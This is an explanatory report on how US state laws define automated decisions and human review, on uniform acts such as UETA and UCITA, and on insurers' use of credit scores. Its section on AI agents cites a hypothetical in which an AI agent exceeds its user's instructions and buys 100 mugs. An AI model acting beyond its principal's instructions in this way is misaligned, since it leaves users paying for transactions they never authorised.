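# Do differing state rules on AI converge or invite evasion?

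## What counts as an automated decision and as human review

Companies in the United States use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job interview, an apartment, a loan, an insurance policy or medical treatment. No federal statute governs the practice as a whole. States and a few cities have written most of the rules, which differ in the decisions they cover and in what they require of firms, such as a notice or an audit. An automated decision is a decision about a person or a transaction that software makes or helps to make. Each law draws its own line between making and helping, and most base it on human review, meaning that a person examines the software's output before the decision takes effect or on appeal.

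When many states regulate the same activity in different words, their rules may converge over time, becoming more alike in text or in practical effect. Firms may also engage in arbitrage, changing where, how or in what legal form they carry out the activity so that a lighter rule applies. Both can happen with the same law. Congress can cut the process short through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and this is now a possibility for the state laws on the most capable AI models.

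### Five triggers, from narrow to broad

A law's trigger is the wording that sets how much software must contribute to a decision before the law applies. For example, a landlord with several thousand apartments might buy a program that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The common triggers follow, from narrowest to broadest.

- "Solely". The law covers a decision only if software made it alone. Connecticut's 2022 privacy act, as first passed, used this word. The landlord is covered if every applicant under 60 gets an automatic rejection, and arguably is not if a leasing agent presses the button.
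- "Substantially replaces". The law also covers decisions where a person is present but does no real deciding. California's privacy regulators chose wording of this kind. An agent who approves whatever the program recommends no longer takes the landlord out.
- "Substantial factor", the phrase in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Now the agent may read the whole file and make up her own mind, and the law still applies if the score weighed heavily with her.
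- "Materially influences". The score made a difference that matters, even if other things mattered more. Suppose the agent only uses it to order the pile, and the applicants at the bottom get a quicker look.
- "Facilitates". Any real help counts, so a program that summarises applications without scoring them could be enough. California's employment regulations use this verb.

The order follows the ordinary meaning of the words, but a statute's definitions can change it. Colorado's 2024 definition of "substantial factor" covered AI output that assists in a decision and is capable of altering its outcome, which is much broader than the phrase sounds. "Substantially replaces" can be nearly as narrow as "solely" or much broader, depending on whether the reviewer must understand the score, look at other information and have the power to overrule the score.

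### Adding a person

A narrow trigger gives the firm a cheap way to avoid the law. Suppose the landlord handles 100,000 applications a year in a state with a "solely" trigger and pays reviewers $30 an hour. A reviewer who clears 400 files in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, at a cost of 60 cents per file, or $60,000 for the year. If complying with the law (notices, testing, appeals, exposure to lawsuits) would cost more than that, the landlord saves money by hiring reviewers so that the law no longer applies. If each file took twenty minutes, review would cost $1 million, and compliance might well be cheaper.

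So the trigger's effect depends largely on what the law says about the quality of the review. Firms that add a person look the same from the outside, but some will have done roughly what the legislature hoped for. In those firms, the reviewer reads the file, notices that the program has confused two people with the same name, and overrules it. Others will have gained an exemption through nominal review, where a person approves the output without examining the case.

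Broad triggers close this loophole but create other problems. Read literally, a law covering any tool that "facilitates" a decision applies to a spreadsheet or a calculator. Legislators respond by listing exempt tools, and lawyers then argue about whether a product belongs on the list. Broad wording also gives more businesses a reason to oppose the bill.

### Human review as an exit and as a duty

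Human review can take a system out of a law's scope, as in the cases above, but other laws apply to the system anyway and require human review as a safeguard. For example, the Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (2024) describes federal rules of the time and a California bill that both required government agencies to give notice and the chance of a human review when they used AI to make a determination about someone.

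Human review as a safeguard and human review as a way to avoid the law look alike on paper but leave very different evidence. Where review is a safeguard, the applicant has received a notice and can ask for a person. The request leaves records of how long the answer took and how often the reviewer changed the result, which a regulator who suspects nominal review can examine. A firm that uses reviewers to stay outside the law owes no notice, so rejected applicants may never learn that a score existed and won't complain about a review they don't know about. A legislature that covers only "solely" automated decisions and lists human review among the remedies in effect lets each firm choose between a review of its own design and the one in the statute.

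### How state rules come together

State laws can converge when a national body drafts a model law for states to enact, or when a legislator copies a neighbouring state's statute and edits it. Maxeiner (2009), in *Uniform Law and Its Impact on National Laws*, ranks imitation among the most important ways in which American law becomes more alike, and regards the success of formal uniform laws as limited. Copying can produce considerable uniformity without a national draft. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1995), in *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, studied state statutes on limited liability companies, a business form that states wrote into law one by one. They found substantial uniformity on the points where its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and concluded that herd behaviour did not explain it.

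Regulators can also converge through joint supervision, without amending any statutes. When several states examine a firm together or share their findings, the firm faces one set of questions even though the states' laws differ. Insurance regulators have long worked this way.

Finally, firms may bring about convergence themselves. A company that finds it awkward to run fifty versions of its business may apply the strictest state's rule everywhere. Political scientists call this the California effect, after carmakers that built to California's emission limits. It is unclear how far the effect applies to software. Building two versions of a car is expensive, but a program can check the applicant's address and show a notice only where the law requires one. The effect should be stronger for things a firm does once for all states, such as training a model.

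### How firms avoid a rule

Moving is the oldest way to avoid a state's rules, and people use it as well as firms. Gary and Rosenberg (2021), in *Wisconsin’s Role in the Uniform Law Commission*, recount how parents used to take a child to another state in the hope of a better custody ruling. A uniform act of 1968 addressed the problem, and every state enacted it. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999), in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, point out that a firm has some control over which law binds it, because it can choose where to locate and which law to name in its contracts. That control is weaker for decisions about people, because most state laws on automated decisions depend on where the affected person lives or works. A landlord with apartments in Denver would therefore gain little by moving its head office to Texas.

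A firm can try to avoid a rule on automated decisions by redefining the activity, calling the score a "recommendation" or "decision support" and claiming that the decision happens elsewhere. It can also change legal form, so that a vendor, an affiliate or a bank chartered in another state makes the decision and the regulated company only receives the result. Or it can comply only on paper, with a notice deep in the terms of service and a reviewer who doesn't review anything. Adding a person can be either redefinition or paper compliance, depending on what that person does.

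### Who writes model laws

The Uniform Law Commission was founded in 1892 and was called the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws until 2007. Its founders feared that Congress would preempt state laws if they stayed inconsistent. It now has more than 300 unpaid commissioners, all lawyers appointed by the states. Gary and Rosenberg, who work for Wisconsin's legislature, describe its procedure. Twice a year a committee invites proposals. A study committee may then look into whether an act is needed and whether states would pass it. If the Commission's executive committee approves, a drafting committee takes over. A hired expert, usually a law professor, writes the text, and industry and other interested groups sit in as observers. Study usually takes at least a year and drafting at least two. At the end, each state delegation casts one vote, and an act needs at least twenty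 votes to go to the legislatures.

Some of these texts are "uniform" acts, which the Commission hopes many states will pass nearly word for word. Others are "model" acts, which can achieve their purpose even if states adopt only parts of them. The Commission generally avoids subjects where political differences make wide enactment unlikely.

In a 1999 article on a proposed act covering software licences, Kobayashi and Ribstein argued that the Commission's process is unsuited to fast-moving technology. The Commission tends to wait until the direction of state legislation is clear, by which time its text may no longer be useful, and revising an act means repeating the slow process. They also argued that holding drafting meetings around the country favours lobbyists with travel budgets. They proposed letting the parties to a contract choose the governing law. That remedy works poorly here, since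 a rejected tenant has no contract in which to make that choice, but their argument about timing does not depend on it.

Two bodies draft model laws for insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) consists of the states' chief insurance regulators. Under its procedures, a new model law should concern a subject that needs a national standard, and members should be committed to pushing for it in their own states. Unlike the Uniform Law Commission, the NAIC can press states to adopt some laws, because it accredits state insurance departments and requires certain insurer solvency laws for accreditation. Commissioners can also issue a model bulletin, which explains how they read existing law, without a vote in any legislature. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) consists of state lawmakers, and its model acts begin with a legislator who sponsors a draft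 and takes it through a committee. Its members meet three times a year. NCOIL (2026) reported that they held a formal dialogue with the NAIC at the summer 2026 meeting in Boston. Because the NAIC represents those who enforce insurance law and NCOIL represents those who pass it, the two can produce competing texts on the same subject.

### How often states adopt them

In the best-known count, the law professor James J. White reviewed the Commission's first century in 1991. Maxeiner reports that White found roughly 200 acts, of which at least forty states had adopted about one in ten and fewer than ten states had adopted more than half.

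In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) compared the costs and benefits of uniformity for the Commission's proposals with what legislatures did. They found that states tend to adopt the acts for which uniformity is worth having, but that the Commission also proposes many for which it is not, and its prestige gets some of those passed anyway. Their measure of when uniformity is "efficient" is open to argument, and both are sceptical of central drafting in general. Still, the first finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislatures adopt whatever the Commission proposes.

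Adoption of individual acts since then has varied just as widely. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act was law in 52 jurisdictions by 2025, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025). About two-thirds of the states had the Uniform Trust Code of 2000 when Gary and Rosenberg wrote. The Commission also revised the sales and leases articles of the Uniform Commercial Code, its most celebrated work, but withdrew the revisions in 2011 after eight years without an enactment. Wisconsin's record suggests a slowdown. The state enacted 147 uniform or model acts between 1983 and early 2021, close to four a year, but only 12 of them in the last four two-year sessions. That is only one state, and the drop may be due as much to Wisconsin politics as to the Commission.

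Counts of adoptions also overstate how similar the laws are. Legislatures amend the text as they enact it, and an interest group that lost at the drafting stage has what Maxeiner calls "fifty chances" to get the change it wanted. Each state's courts then interpret the text independently.

### What the Commission has done on AI

In September 2023 the Commission set up a study committee on the use of AI by state government. The committee's charge, which the credit-reporting trade association CDIA reproduces, covers procurement, audits, disclosure, bias, and redress and appeal for people affected. It does not cover private employers, insurers or landlords, so it excludes most of the decisions that state AI laws now regulate.

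The committee's April 2024 survey found that state bills took different approaches. One Alaska bill would have required agencies to get a person's consent before acquiring sensitive data for an AI system, and would have let people sue over serious violations. A New York bill would have banned the government from procuring AI unless a law specifically allowed it.

Two years later the committee was still on the Commission's list of *Study Committees*, the stage before drafting. None of the seven committees that the Commission announced in February 2026 deals with AI, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). At the July 2026 annual meeting the delegations approved four acts and debated three more, none of them on AI, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). The closest topic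 on the agenda is a study of mental privacy and neural data. If the Commission appointed a drafting committee on government AI early in 2027, the usual two years of drafting would run into 2029.

Connecticut already forbids its agencies to use AI systems that cause unlawful discrimination, and California requires agencies to assess risks before they deploy a system, according to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*. A Wyoming legislative committee has a working draft for the 2027 session, *Regulation of AI automated decision-making systems* (2026), on the subject the Commission is studying. Other national bodies are also working on AI law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of legislators and businesses, offers a *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* that would create a state office to identify regulatory barriers to AI, which is nearly the opposite of what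 the Colorado drafters intended in 2024. The American Law Institute, which writes chiefly for judges, is still working on its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, with a meeting of its advisers in June 2026.

### Four questions

Differing state rules on cheques were costly for banks, which were organised businesses that could lobby for a uniform law. When a rejected tenant has fewer rights in one state than in the next, the tenant is worse off and the landlord may benefit. Ribstein and Kobayashi's finding suggests that model laws should do better in cases like that of the banks.

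Software can move to another state, but the apartment, the job and the patient mostly cannot, so how easily a company can avoid a state's AI rule depends a lot on which of them the statute attaches to.

Whether a law on automated decisions applies depends as much on its definition of human review as on whether it covers only decisions made "solely" by an automated system or also those the system "facilitates". The definition determines how much human involvement a company needs to avoid the law.

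Laws also differ in who checks whether they cover a firm's software. Some give the task to an agency that can demand records, and some to private plaintiffs. Others in practice leave it to the firm, which need not tell anyone what it concludes.

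## Electronic contracts: two uniform acts from 1999

In July 1999 the Uniform Law Commission approved two acts with rules for contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or UETA, is now law in every state except New York. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, which mainly governs software licences, passed in two states, and five others enacted laws to block it. The commission's prestige and the technology were the same for both acts, so neither can explain the difference.

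### How UETA binds people through their programs

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) to clear away old statutes that got in the way of electronic business. Its preface cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled cheques. Under UETA, an electronic copy is enough. The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves the rest of contract law unchanged.

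Software needed its own rule because a contract requires two parties to agree, and a computer can't intend anything. The act defines an "automated transaction" as an electronic one in which one or both parties' records are "not reviewed by an individual in the ordinary course". An "electronic agent" is a program that a party uses to start an action or answer a message without anyone's review. Despite the name, the drafters regarded it as a tool whose user is responsible for what it does. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing it will complete the order.

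Suppose a chain of garages sets its stock system to order 500 brake pads whenever fewer than 200 are left. One night the count drops to 199 and the system sends an order to a supplier, whose own program checks the price, confirms the order and books a truck. Nobody at either company sees this until morning. The companies have a contract under section 14, and under section 9 the order is the garage chain's own act, as if an employee had typed it. The chain can't object that nobody intended to buy brake pads that night, because in the drafters' view the intention comes from programming and using the machine. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

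The rules on mistakes are more detailed. If the order for 500 becomes 5,000 in transmission, and the companies had agreed on a check that would have caught the change, a company that ran the check can cancel the order if the other skipped it. If the garage chain's program malfunctions and orders 5,000, the chain usually has to rely on the general law of mistake and its contract.

A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program gets more protection. Suppose a home mechanic types 1000 instead of 100 on the supplier's website. She can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the supplier promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. No contract term can remove this right, but the supplier can prevent it from arising by adding a confirmation screen, as the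 drafters suggested, so that only the ordinary law of mistake applies.

UETA's definition depends on the absence of human review, much as a "solely" trigger does, but it gives firms almost no reason to add a reviewer. If the supplier has a clerk approve each order, the transaction still counts as automated because nobody reviews the garage chain's side. If both companies used clerks, the transaction would fall outside the definition, but they would still have a contract under much older rules. Falling within the definition mostly helps a firm because it makes the deal certain. The main burden is the mechanic's right to cancel, which a supplier can avoid by adding a confirmation screen. That costs far less than a clerk, and it is what the drafters hoped suppliers would do.

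### UCITA and the bomb shelters

The Commission first planned UCITA as Article 2B of the Uniform Commercial Code. According to vLex's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, the drafts satisfied neither the companies nor the consumers they would affect, and the Commission issued a narrower act instead. The American Law Institute, its partner on the Code, took no part in the final version. UCITA's drafters argued that uncertain or outdated rules discourage people from making contracts and raise their costs, an argument also made for UETA.

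Like UETA, UCITA let programs make contracts, but it also governed much of their content. It supported licences whose terms buyers saw only after paying, as long as buyers who rejected the terms could get a refund. It let vendors disable software remotely in some disputes, a remedy known as electronic self-help. It also gave the parties wide freedom to choose which state's law applied, and in practice whoever wrote the form made that choice.

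Many critics thought that this weakened consumer protection and favoured software producers, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. Library associations and companies that bought software also campaigned against the act, and the companies' opposition may have mattered most. Linux Today's *Maryland legislature caves to UCITA but Iowa may offer a safe haven* reproduces a column from the trade magazine InfoWorld warning that hidden self-help mechanisms inside a company's network would be a serious security risk. The column credits several Iowa corporations with promoting that state's defence against UCITA, over the objections of software lobbyists.

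Virginia and Maryland had enacted UCITA by April 2000. Its choice-of-law rule made these laws matter in other states, because a publisher could name Virginia law in a licence sold to a customer in Iowa. Lawyers at Reed Smith (1999) had pointed out that enactment in the publishers' home states could affect customers in every state.

The states that objected passed what became known as bomb-shelter laws. If a licence names the law of a UCITA state, a resident can have the clause set aside and home-state law applied instead. Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia used identical wording, according to WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground*. Vermont followed in 2003. Idaho added the broadest version in 2007 (Idaho Statutes, *Computer information agreements*). It also covers licences that name no state's law, which matters because UCITA's default rule for online deliveries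 pointed to the seller's home state. The parties can't waive the Idaho law.

Iowa and Vermont put their bomb shelters against UCITA in the same legislation as UETA, so each adopted one of the Commission's 1999 acts while guarding against the other. Iowa's shelter is still in the Iowa Code (2026). The Commission amended UCITA in response to critics. For example, it added that other laws continue to apply when a seller hides a known defect. But no state beyond the first two enacted the act. More states adopted shelters than adopted UCITA, and at least three of them copied theirs, with no national draft to work from.

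UCITA's choice-of-law rule came close to the remedy Kobayashi and Ribstein had recommended, but in a standard-form licence the seller chooses the law. The shelter laws addressed this simply, by making the outcome depend on where the customer lives, which a publisher can't change, instead of on a clause the publisher writes.

### How much the federal incentive explains

California was the first state to enact UETA, in 1999, and materials from the American Corporate Counsel Association (2001) count 23 states that had adopted all or part of it. The last two states to adopt it took much longer. Washington enacted it in 2020 and Illinois, the 49th state, in June 2021, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021). Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* counts 52 adopting jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia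 and U.S. territories. The remaining state, New York, has had its own electronic signature law since 1999.

One obvious explanation is the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, which President Clinton signed on June 30, 2000. It makes electronic signatures and records valid in interstate commerce and displaces state laws that require paper. It also validates contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. Under title 15, section 7002 of the U.S. Code, a state can replace the federal rule by enacting UETA as the Commission approved it in 1999. It can also do so by passing a different law that is consistent with E-SIGN, favours no particular technology and, if it dates from after E-SIGN, refers to the federal act. Enacting UETA is safer because it avoids disputes over whether the state's own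 wording is consistent with E-SIGN.

New Jersey is the best evidence that this worked. In 1998 the New Jersey Law Revision Commission had advised against redefining "writing" and "signature" across all statutes, the approach UETA takes. Its report *The Federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000) reversed that advice and urged enactment before October 1, when E-SIGN would take effect. The commissioners still thought a few targeted changes would have been enough, but they believed E-SIGN forced a choice and worried it might limit the state's authority over how its own agencies used electronic documents. West Virginia's legislature also had the federal act in mind and stated in its UETA that the statute qualifies for the exception.

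E-SIGN may also have kept the states' versions of UETA alike. A presentation by the law firm Goodwin Procter listed several possible readings of what happens if a state amends UETA. Under the harshest, a state that makes any change loses its whole exemption from E-SIGN, so a cautious legislature would copy the official text. Not all states did. California's list of exempt transactions is much longer than the uniform version's, as DLA Piper (2021) noted.

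The incentive probably sped up a process already under way. California acted before E-SIGN existed. Supporters of E-SIGN promoted it as a stopgap until states could enact UETA, and Congress borrowed many of UETA's provisions for it. States also lost little by holding out, because they got a similar federal rule anyway, which is presumably why Illinois could wait 21 years. Canada offers a rough comparison. Its provinces make their own contract law, and all of them except Quebec adopted a uniform electronic commerce act of 1999, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. They did so by the early 2000s without a law like E-SIGN to push them.

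UCITA's tilt towards sellers explains its fate better than the missing federal incentive, which might explain why legislatures ignored the act but not why five of them passed laws against it. UETA barely changed the bargain between buyers and sellers, so hardly anyone stood to lose, and banks and merchants gained from having one rule. UCITA moved rights from software buyers to sellers, and some of those buyers were corporations with their own lobbyists.

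UETA therefore probably spread mainly because the stakes were low and the benefits shared, with E-SIGN speeding adoption and keeping states somewhat closer to the uniform text. Two acts are too few to settle the matter, and these two also differed in length and ambition. UETA is short and procedural, whereas UCITA was a detailed code for an industry whose practices were still changing.

### AI agents under a 1999 text

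AI systems that shop, negotiate and pay for their users now test UETA's assumption that a program does only what its owner programmed. In a comment to the 1999 text, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws anticipated programs that learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and left it to courts to expand the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

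The old answer to who is bound has held up well. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's most recent restatement of agency law, argues in a forthcoming article that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", not a legal agent of either. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik 2026) endorses that view and adds that the software's capacity to operate independently makes no legal difference. UETA's drafters took a similar view of tools.

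Errors are harder to resolve under UETA. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) imagines an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and leaves its user paying for 100 self-heating mugs of matcha tea, and points to UETA's error rule as a way to reverse such purchases. That rule covers an individual's mistake when dealing with another person's program. If the user typed 100 by accident and the agent belongs to the store, she has a good case. If her own agent misread a sensible request, the error is the program's, which the drafters' comment leaves to the general law of mistake. When a technology company runs the agent on her behalf, it isn't obvious whose agent it is.

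The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 for countries to enact, goes further on several of these points. It expressly covers systems whose output varies when the input stays the same. It also assumes that people often contract through systems that someone else operates. If the parties haven't agreed on how to attribute an action, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An optional article prevents the other side from relying on an action that it knew or should have known the user could not reasonably have expected. A store whose software accepts a household's order for 100 heated mugs might lose under that article. The article is optional because some delegates feared that it would interfere with national contract law.

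UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) explains that a system is automated if it can act without *necessary* human review, so oversight alone does not exempt it. If a clerk glances at each of the garage chain's orders but they go out regardless, one could argue under UETA about whether that is review. Under the model law the system is plainly automated, because it didn't need the clerk. Similar wording in a law on hiring or lending would keep some firms from avoiding the law through nominal review, though a firm could respond by designing the software to wait for a click.

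UETA also leaves open what an AI agent has agreed to, since section 14 refers that question to other law. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* gives the example of a user who sends an agent to buy a replacement filter and may or may not have accepted the merchant's arbitration clause. Merchants can also refuse to deal with agents. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* describes a preliminary injunction that a federal court granted Amazon against the AI company Perplexity in March 2026 under federal hacking law. The court held that a user's permission did not override Amazon's ban on Perplexity's shopping agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that, for now, the companies that offer these agents manage much of the risk themselves through contract terms, features that prevent errors and logs of what the agent did.

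The study committees that the Uniform Law Commission listed in spring 2026 do not include one on revising UETA. E-SIGN would complicate a revision, because its safe route for states is to enact the 1999 text. A state that enacted an updated UETA with rules for AI agents would probably have to defend the new parts as consistent with the federal act, so the incentive that helped make state law uniform now discourages states from updating it.

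CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents, with duties like those of a fiduciary. A month later Delaware proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). Companies from anywhere can incorporate in Delaware, and other states generally recognise the entities it creates. If the new entity limited who pays for an agent's mistakes, other states would have to decide, as they did with UCITA, whether a rule chosen by the seller should bind their residents.

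## Insurance: credit scores, AI and model laws

American insurers have used software to set prices from people's credit histories since the 1990s. A 1945 federal law leaves insurance regulation mostly to the states, and NCOIL and the NAIC bring state lawmakers and regulators together several times a year. If state rules on automated decisions converge anywhere without pressure from Congress, insurance is a likely place.

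### How a credit score sets a price

A credit-based insurance score predicts how much a customer will cost in claims, whereas an ordinary credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Developers of insurance scores take past policies with known losses, look up each customer's credit record from the start of the policy, and fit a statistical model that links the credit records to the losses, according to the Federal Trade Commission's report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). The inputs include late payments, debt relative to credit limits, and the age of the person's accounts. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, sold the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. The company now estimates that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use such scores where states allow it, according to the NAIC's *Credit-Based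 Insurance Scores* (2026).

Some insurers use the score in underwriting, to decide whether to accept an applicant and which risk pool to place them in. Each pool has its own base premium. Other insurers use the score in rating, to adjust the base premium up or down for the individual.

*Penalized* (Birss, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 608,105 test quotes for home insurance nationwide, holding 157 factors other than credit score constant. A homeowner with a score of about 630 (FICO scores run from 300 to 850) typically paid $1,996 a year more, or 99% more, than an otherwise identical homeowner with a score of about 820. Someone with a low score in one of the safest places in the country could pay as much as someone with a high score in a fairly disaster-prone one. The research comes from two groups that want states to ban pricing by credit score, but the quotes derive from insurers'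 own rate filings.

A few states ban insurers from using credit to set prices. California, Maryland and Massachusetts ban it for home insurance, and California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan ban it for car insurance. Some states allow certain uses and forbid others, according to the NAIC's state-by-state *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025). In Maryland, a car insurer may use credit to price a new policy, but not to refuse one or to raise the premium later. In Minnesota, an insurer may not refuse a car or home customer even partly because of credit.

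Regulators who tried to ban credit scores on their own authority have lost legal challenges. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the state's insurance office had no such power, and the car insurance ban there now rests on a statute. In Washington, a legal challenge overturned the insurance commissioner's 2022 order against scores (NAIC, 2024).

### NCOIL's compromise text

Most states chose a middle course, largely by following one model act. NCOIL adopted its model act on credit information in November 2002, and it spread faster than most of the Uniform Law Commission's acts. By February 2003 legislators in thirteen states had introduced bills based on it (Insurance Journal, *Will Model Credit Bill Score Victories Around the Country*, 2003), and by May 1 nine states had enacted some form of it (Insurance Journal, 2003). In June 2006 the FTC counted 27 states whose rules copied the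 model or came very close. Another 21 had some of the same restrictions, and only Pennsylvania and Vermont had done nothing.

Insurers' trade associations and the main agents' group endorsed the act, and the American Legislative Exchange Council adopted a model act with the same title in spring 2003, according to ALEC Exposed's *Model Act Regarding the Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance Exposed*, a page by the council's critics. The act also had practical appeal for part-time legislatures facing a technical subject. Lynn Knauf of the Alliance of American Insurers said in Insurance Journal's *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (2003) that much of the debate was over before a bill reached a state, because the text already dealt with medical debts and with people who have no score.

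States that copied the model law also copied its small choices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 093-0114* repeats the model nearly word for word, though it omits ZIP codes from the characteristics that a score may not include. The model's list includes ethnic group and nationality but not race. Delaware, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas added race, according to the NAIC's chart.

### What "solely" permits

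The central rule, in section 5 of NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025), is that an insurer may not deny, cancel or refuse to renew a policy "solely on the basis of credit information". It must also consider another factor that is independent of credit and is not one of the forbidden characteristics. A drafting note explains that an insurer may not reject people for falling below a minimum score unless it considers at least one such factor. A similar rule covers renewal prices.

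Suppose a car insurer rejects everyone with a credit score below 600, which breaks the rule. The insurer then replaces its cut-off with a points system that accepts applicants who earn at least 50 points out of 100. Credit counts for up to 90 points, and years with the previous insurer for up to 10. One applicant's credit earns her 35 points. Even with the full 10 points for time with her previous insurer, she would have only 45, so the system rejects her.

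Credit decided her case, since nothing about her insurance history could have changed the result. But the insurer considered another factor, and the model act sets no minimum weight for it. A regulator could argue that a factor that can't change the result hasn't really been considered. That argument would be hard to win on the act's text, and it would fail for applicants whose credit earns between 40 and 49 points, because the second factor can change their result.

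The rule on renewal prices is even easier to satisfy. Every premium depends on something besides credit, such as the model of the car or the age of the roof, so hardly any insurer could base a price solely on credit. A homeowner whose premium doubles because of a low score could not use this rule to challenge the increase.

Section 1 described a landlord who hires reviewers to stay outside a law on "solely" automated decisions. An insurer can avoid a "solely" rule more easily, because it needs only another variable in its formula, and most insurers already had several. Idaho's limit is tighter. An insurer there may not charge more or cancel coverage "primarily" because of credit, and the premium at the worst credit level may be at most twice the premium at the best. The 99% national gap that Birss and colleagues measured would just fit under that cap, but the 181% gap they found in Pennsylvania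 would not.

The model act's other duties apply to any use of credit, so insurers can't avoid them by adding another factor. Insurers must tell applicants that they may check credit and must give up to four main reasons when credit leads to a worse outcome. They must ignore medical collection accounts and, on written request, make reasonable exceptions for people whose credit suffered from events such as divorce, job loss or serious illness. These protections are worth having, but several depend on the customer knowing about them, and a vendor's standardised explanation is enough to meet the duty to give reasons.

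Insurers must also file their scoring models with the state, which keeps them confidential as trade secrets. A few states, however, required insurers to make the models public. Insurers told the FTC that most companies built different models for those states to keep competitors from learning the ones they used elsewhere. The strict states did not set a national standard, because building a separate model for one state cost insurers less than revealing the model they used in other states.

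### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of insurance scores, including whether they stand in for race. The FTC obtained car insurance policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 from five companies with 27% of the market. It added credit scores, Social Security data on race and ethnicity, census data on neighbourhood income, and a separate industry database of claims. It sorted customers into ten equal groups by score and compared what insurers had paid out for each group.

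Scores did predict claims. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much per customer in the lowest-scoring group as in the highest. After the researchers controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. Scores are of little use for predicting an individual's claims. The lowest group had only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, so most people paying the highest credit surcharge would file none that year. The FTC could not establish why credit predicts claims.

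Scores differed widely by race. Among African American customers, 26% fell in the lowest tenth of scores and 3% in the highest, compared with 19% and 5% of Hispanic customers. White and Asian customers were spread fairly evenly across the range. Differences in neighbourhood income, age and sex accounted for only a small part of the racial differences.

The FTC compared two statistical models to test whether credit scores predicted claims only by identifying customers' race or ethnicity. Adding scores to a model with no information about race or income raised the predicted claims of African American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. If scores did nothing else, these increases should have disappeared once the model also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. They fell only slightly, to 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC treated the difference, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points,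 as the proxy effect and called it small. It also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims as well with narrower racial gaps.

Insurers welcomed the report. June Holmes of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America said there should now be "no doubt" about the value of the scores and argued that insurers assess people as individuals, whatever their ethnic or income group, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007). Consumer and civil rights groups called the data "handpicked" in Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007). One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented.

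The critics had a point about the data, which insurance trade associations had assembled for a study of their own. The choice of data probably doesn't explain the main result, because Texas regulators found the same link between scores and claims using data from six insurers. The proxy estimate is less reliable, because the researchers knew income only by neighbourhood. But better data could not settle much of the dispute, which was about whether a score that predicts claims accurately is fair or discriminatory if it costs African American drivers about 10% more on average. The dispute continued in August 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators challenged six insurers over credit-based pricing (Finkelstein, 2026, *Insurers under fire for using credit scores to set rates*).

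The policies the FTC studied predate NCOIL's act, so the study can't show what the act changed. The 2024 quotes suggest the act did little to narrow the price gap between customers with low and high credit. That gap is widest in Pennsylvania, which had no rules on scoring in 2006, but second widest in Arizona, one of the first nine states to enact a version of the act.

### The NAIC's bulletin on AI

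In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, a faster instrument than a model law because it needed no votes in state legislatures. The bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance law, including the ban on unfair trade practices, applies to decisions that AI makes or supports, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott (2024). Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written AI programme covering governance, notice to consumers, risk management, internal controls and the supervision of vendors, and be ready to answer regulators' questions about it, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025).

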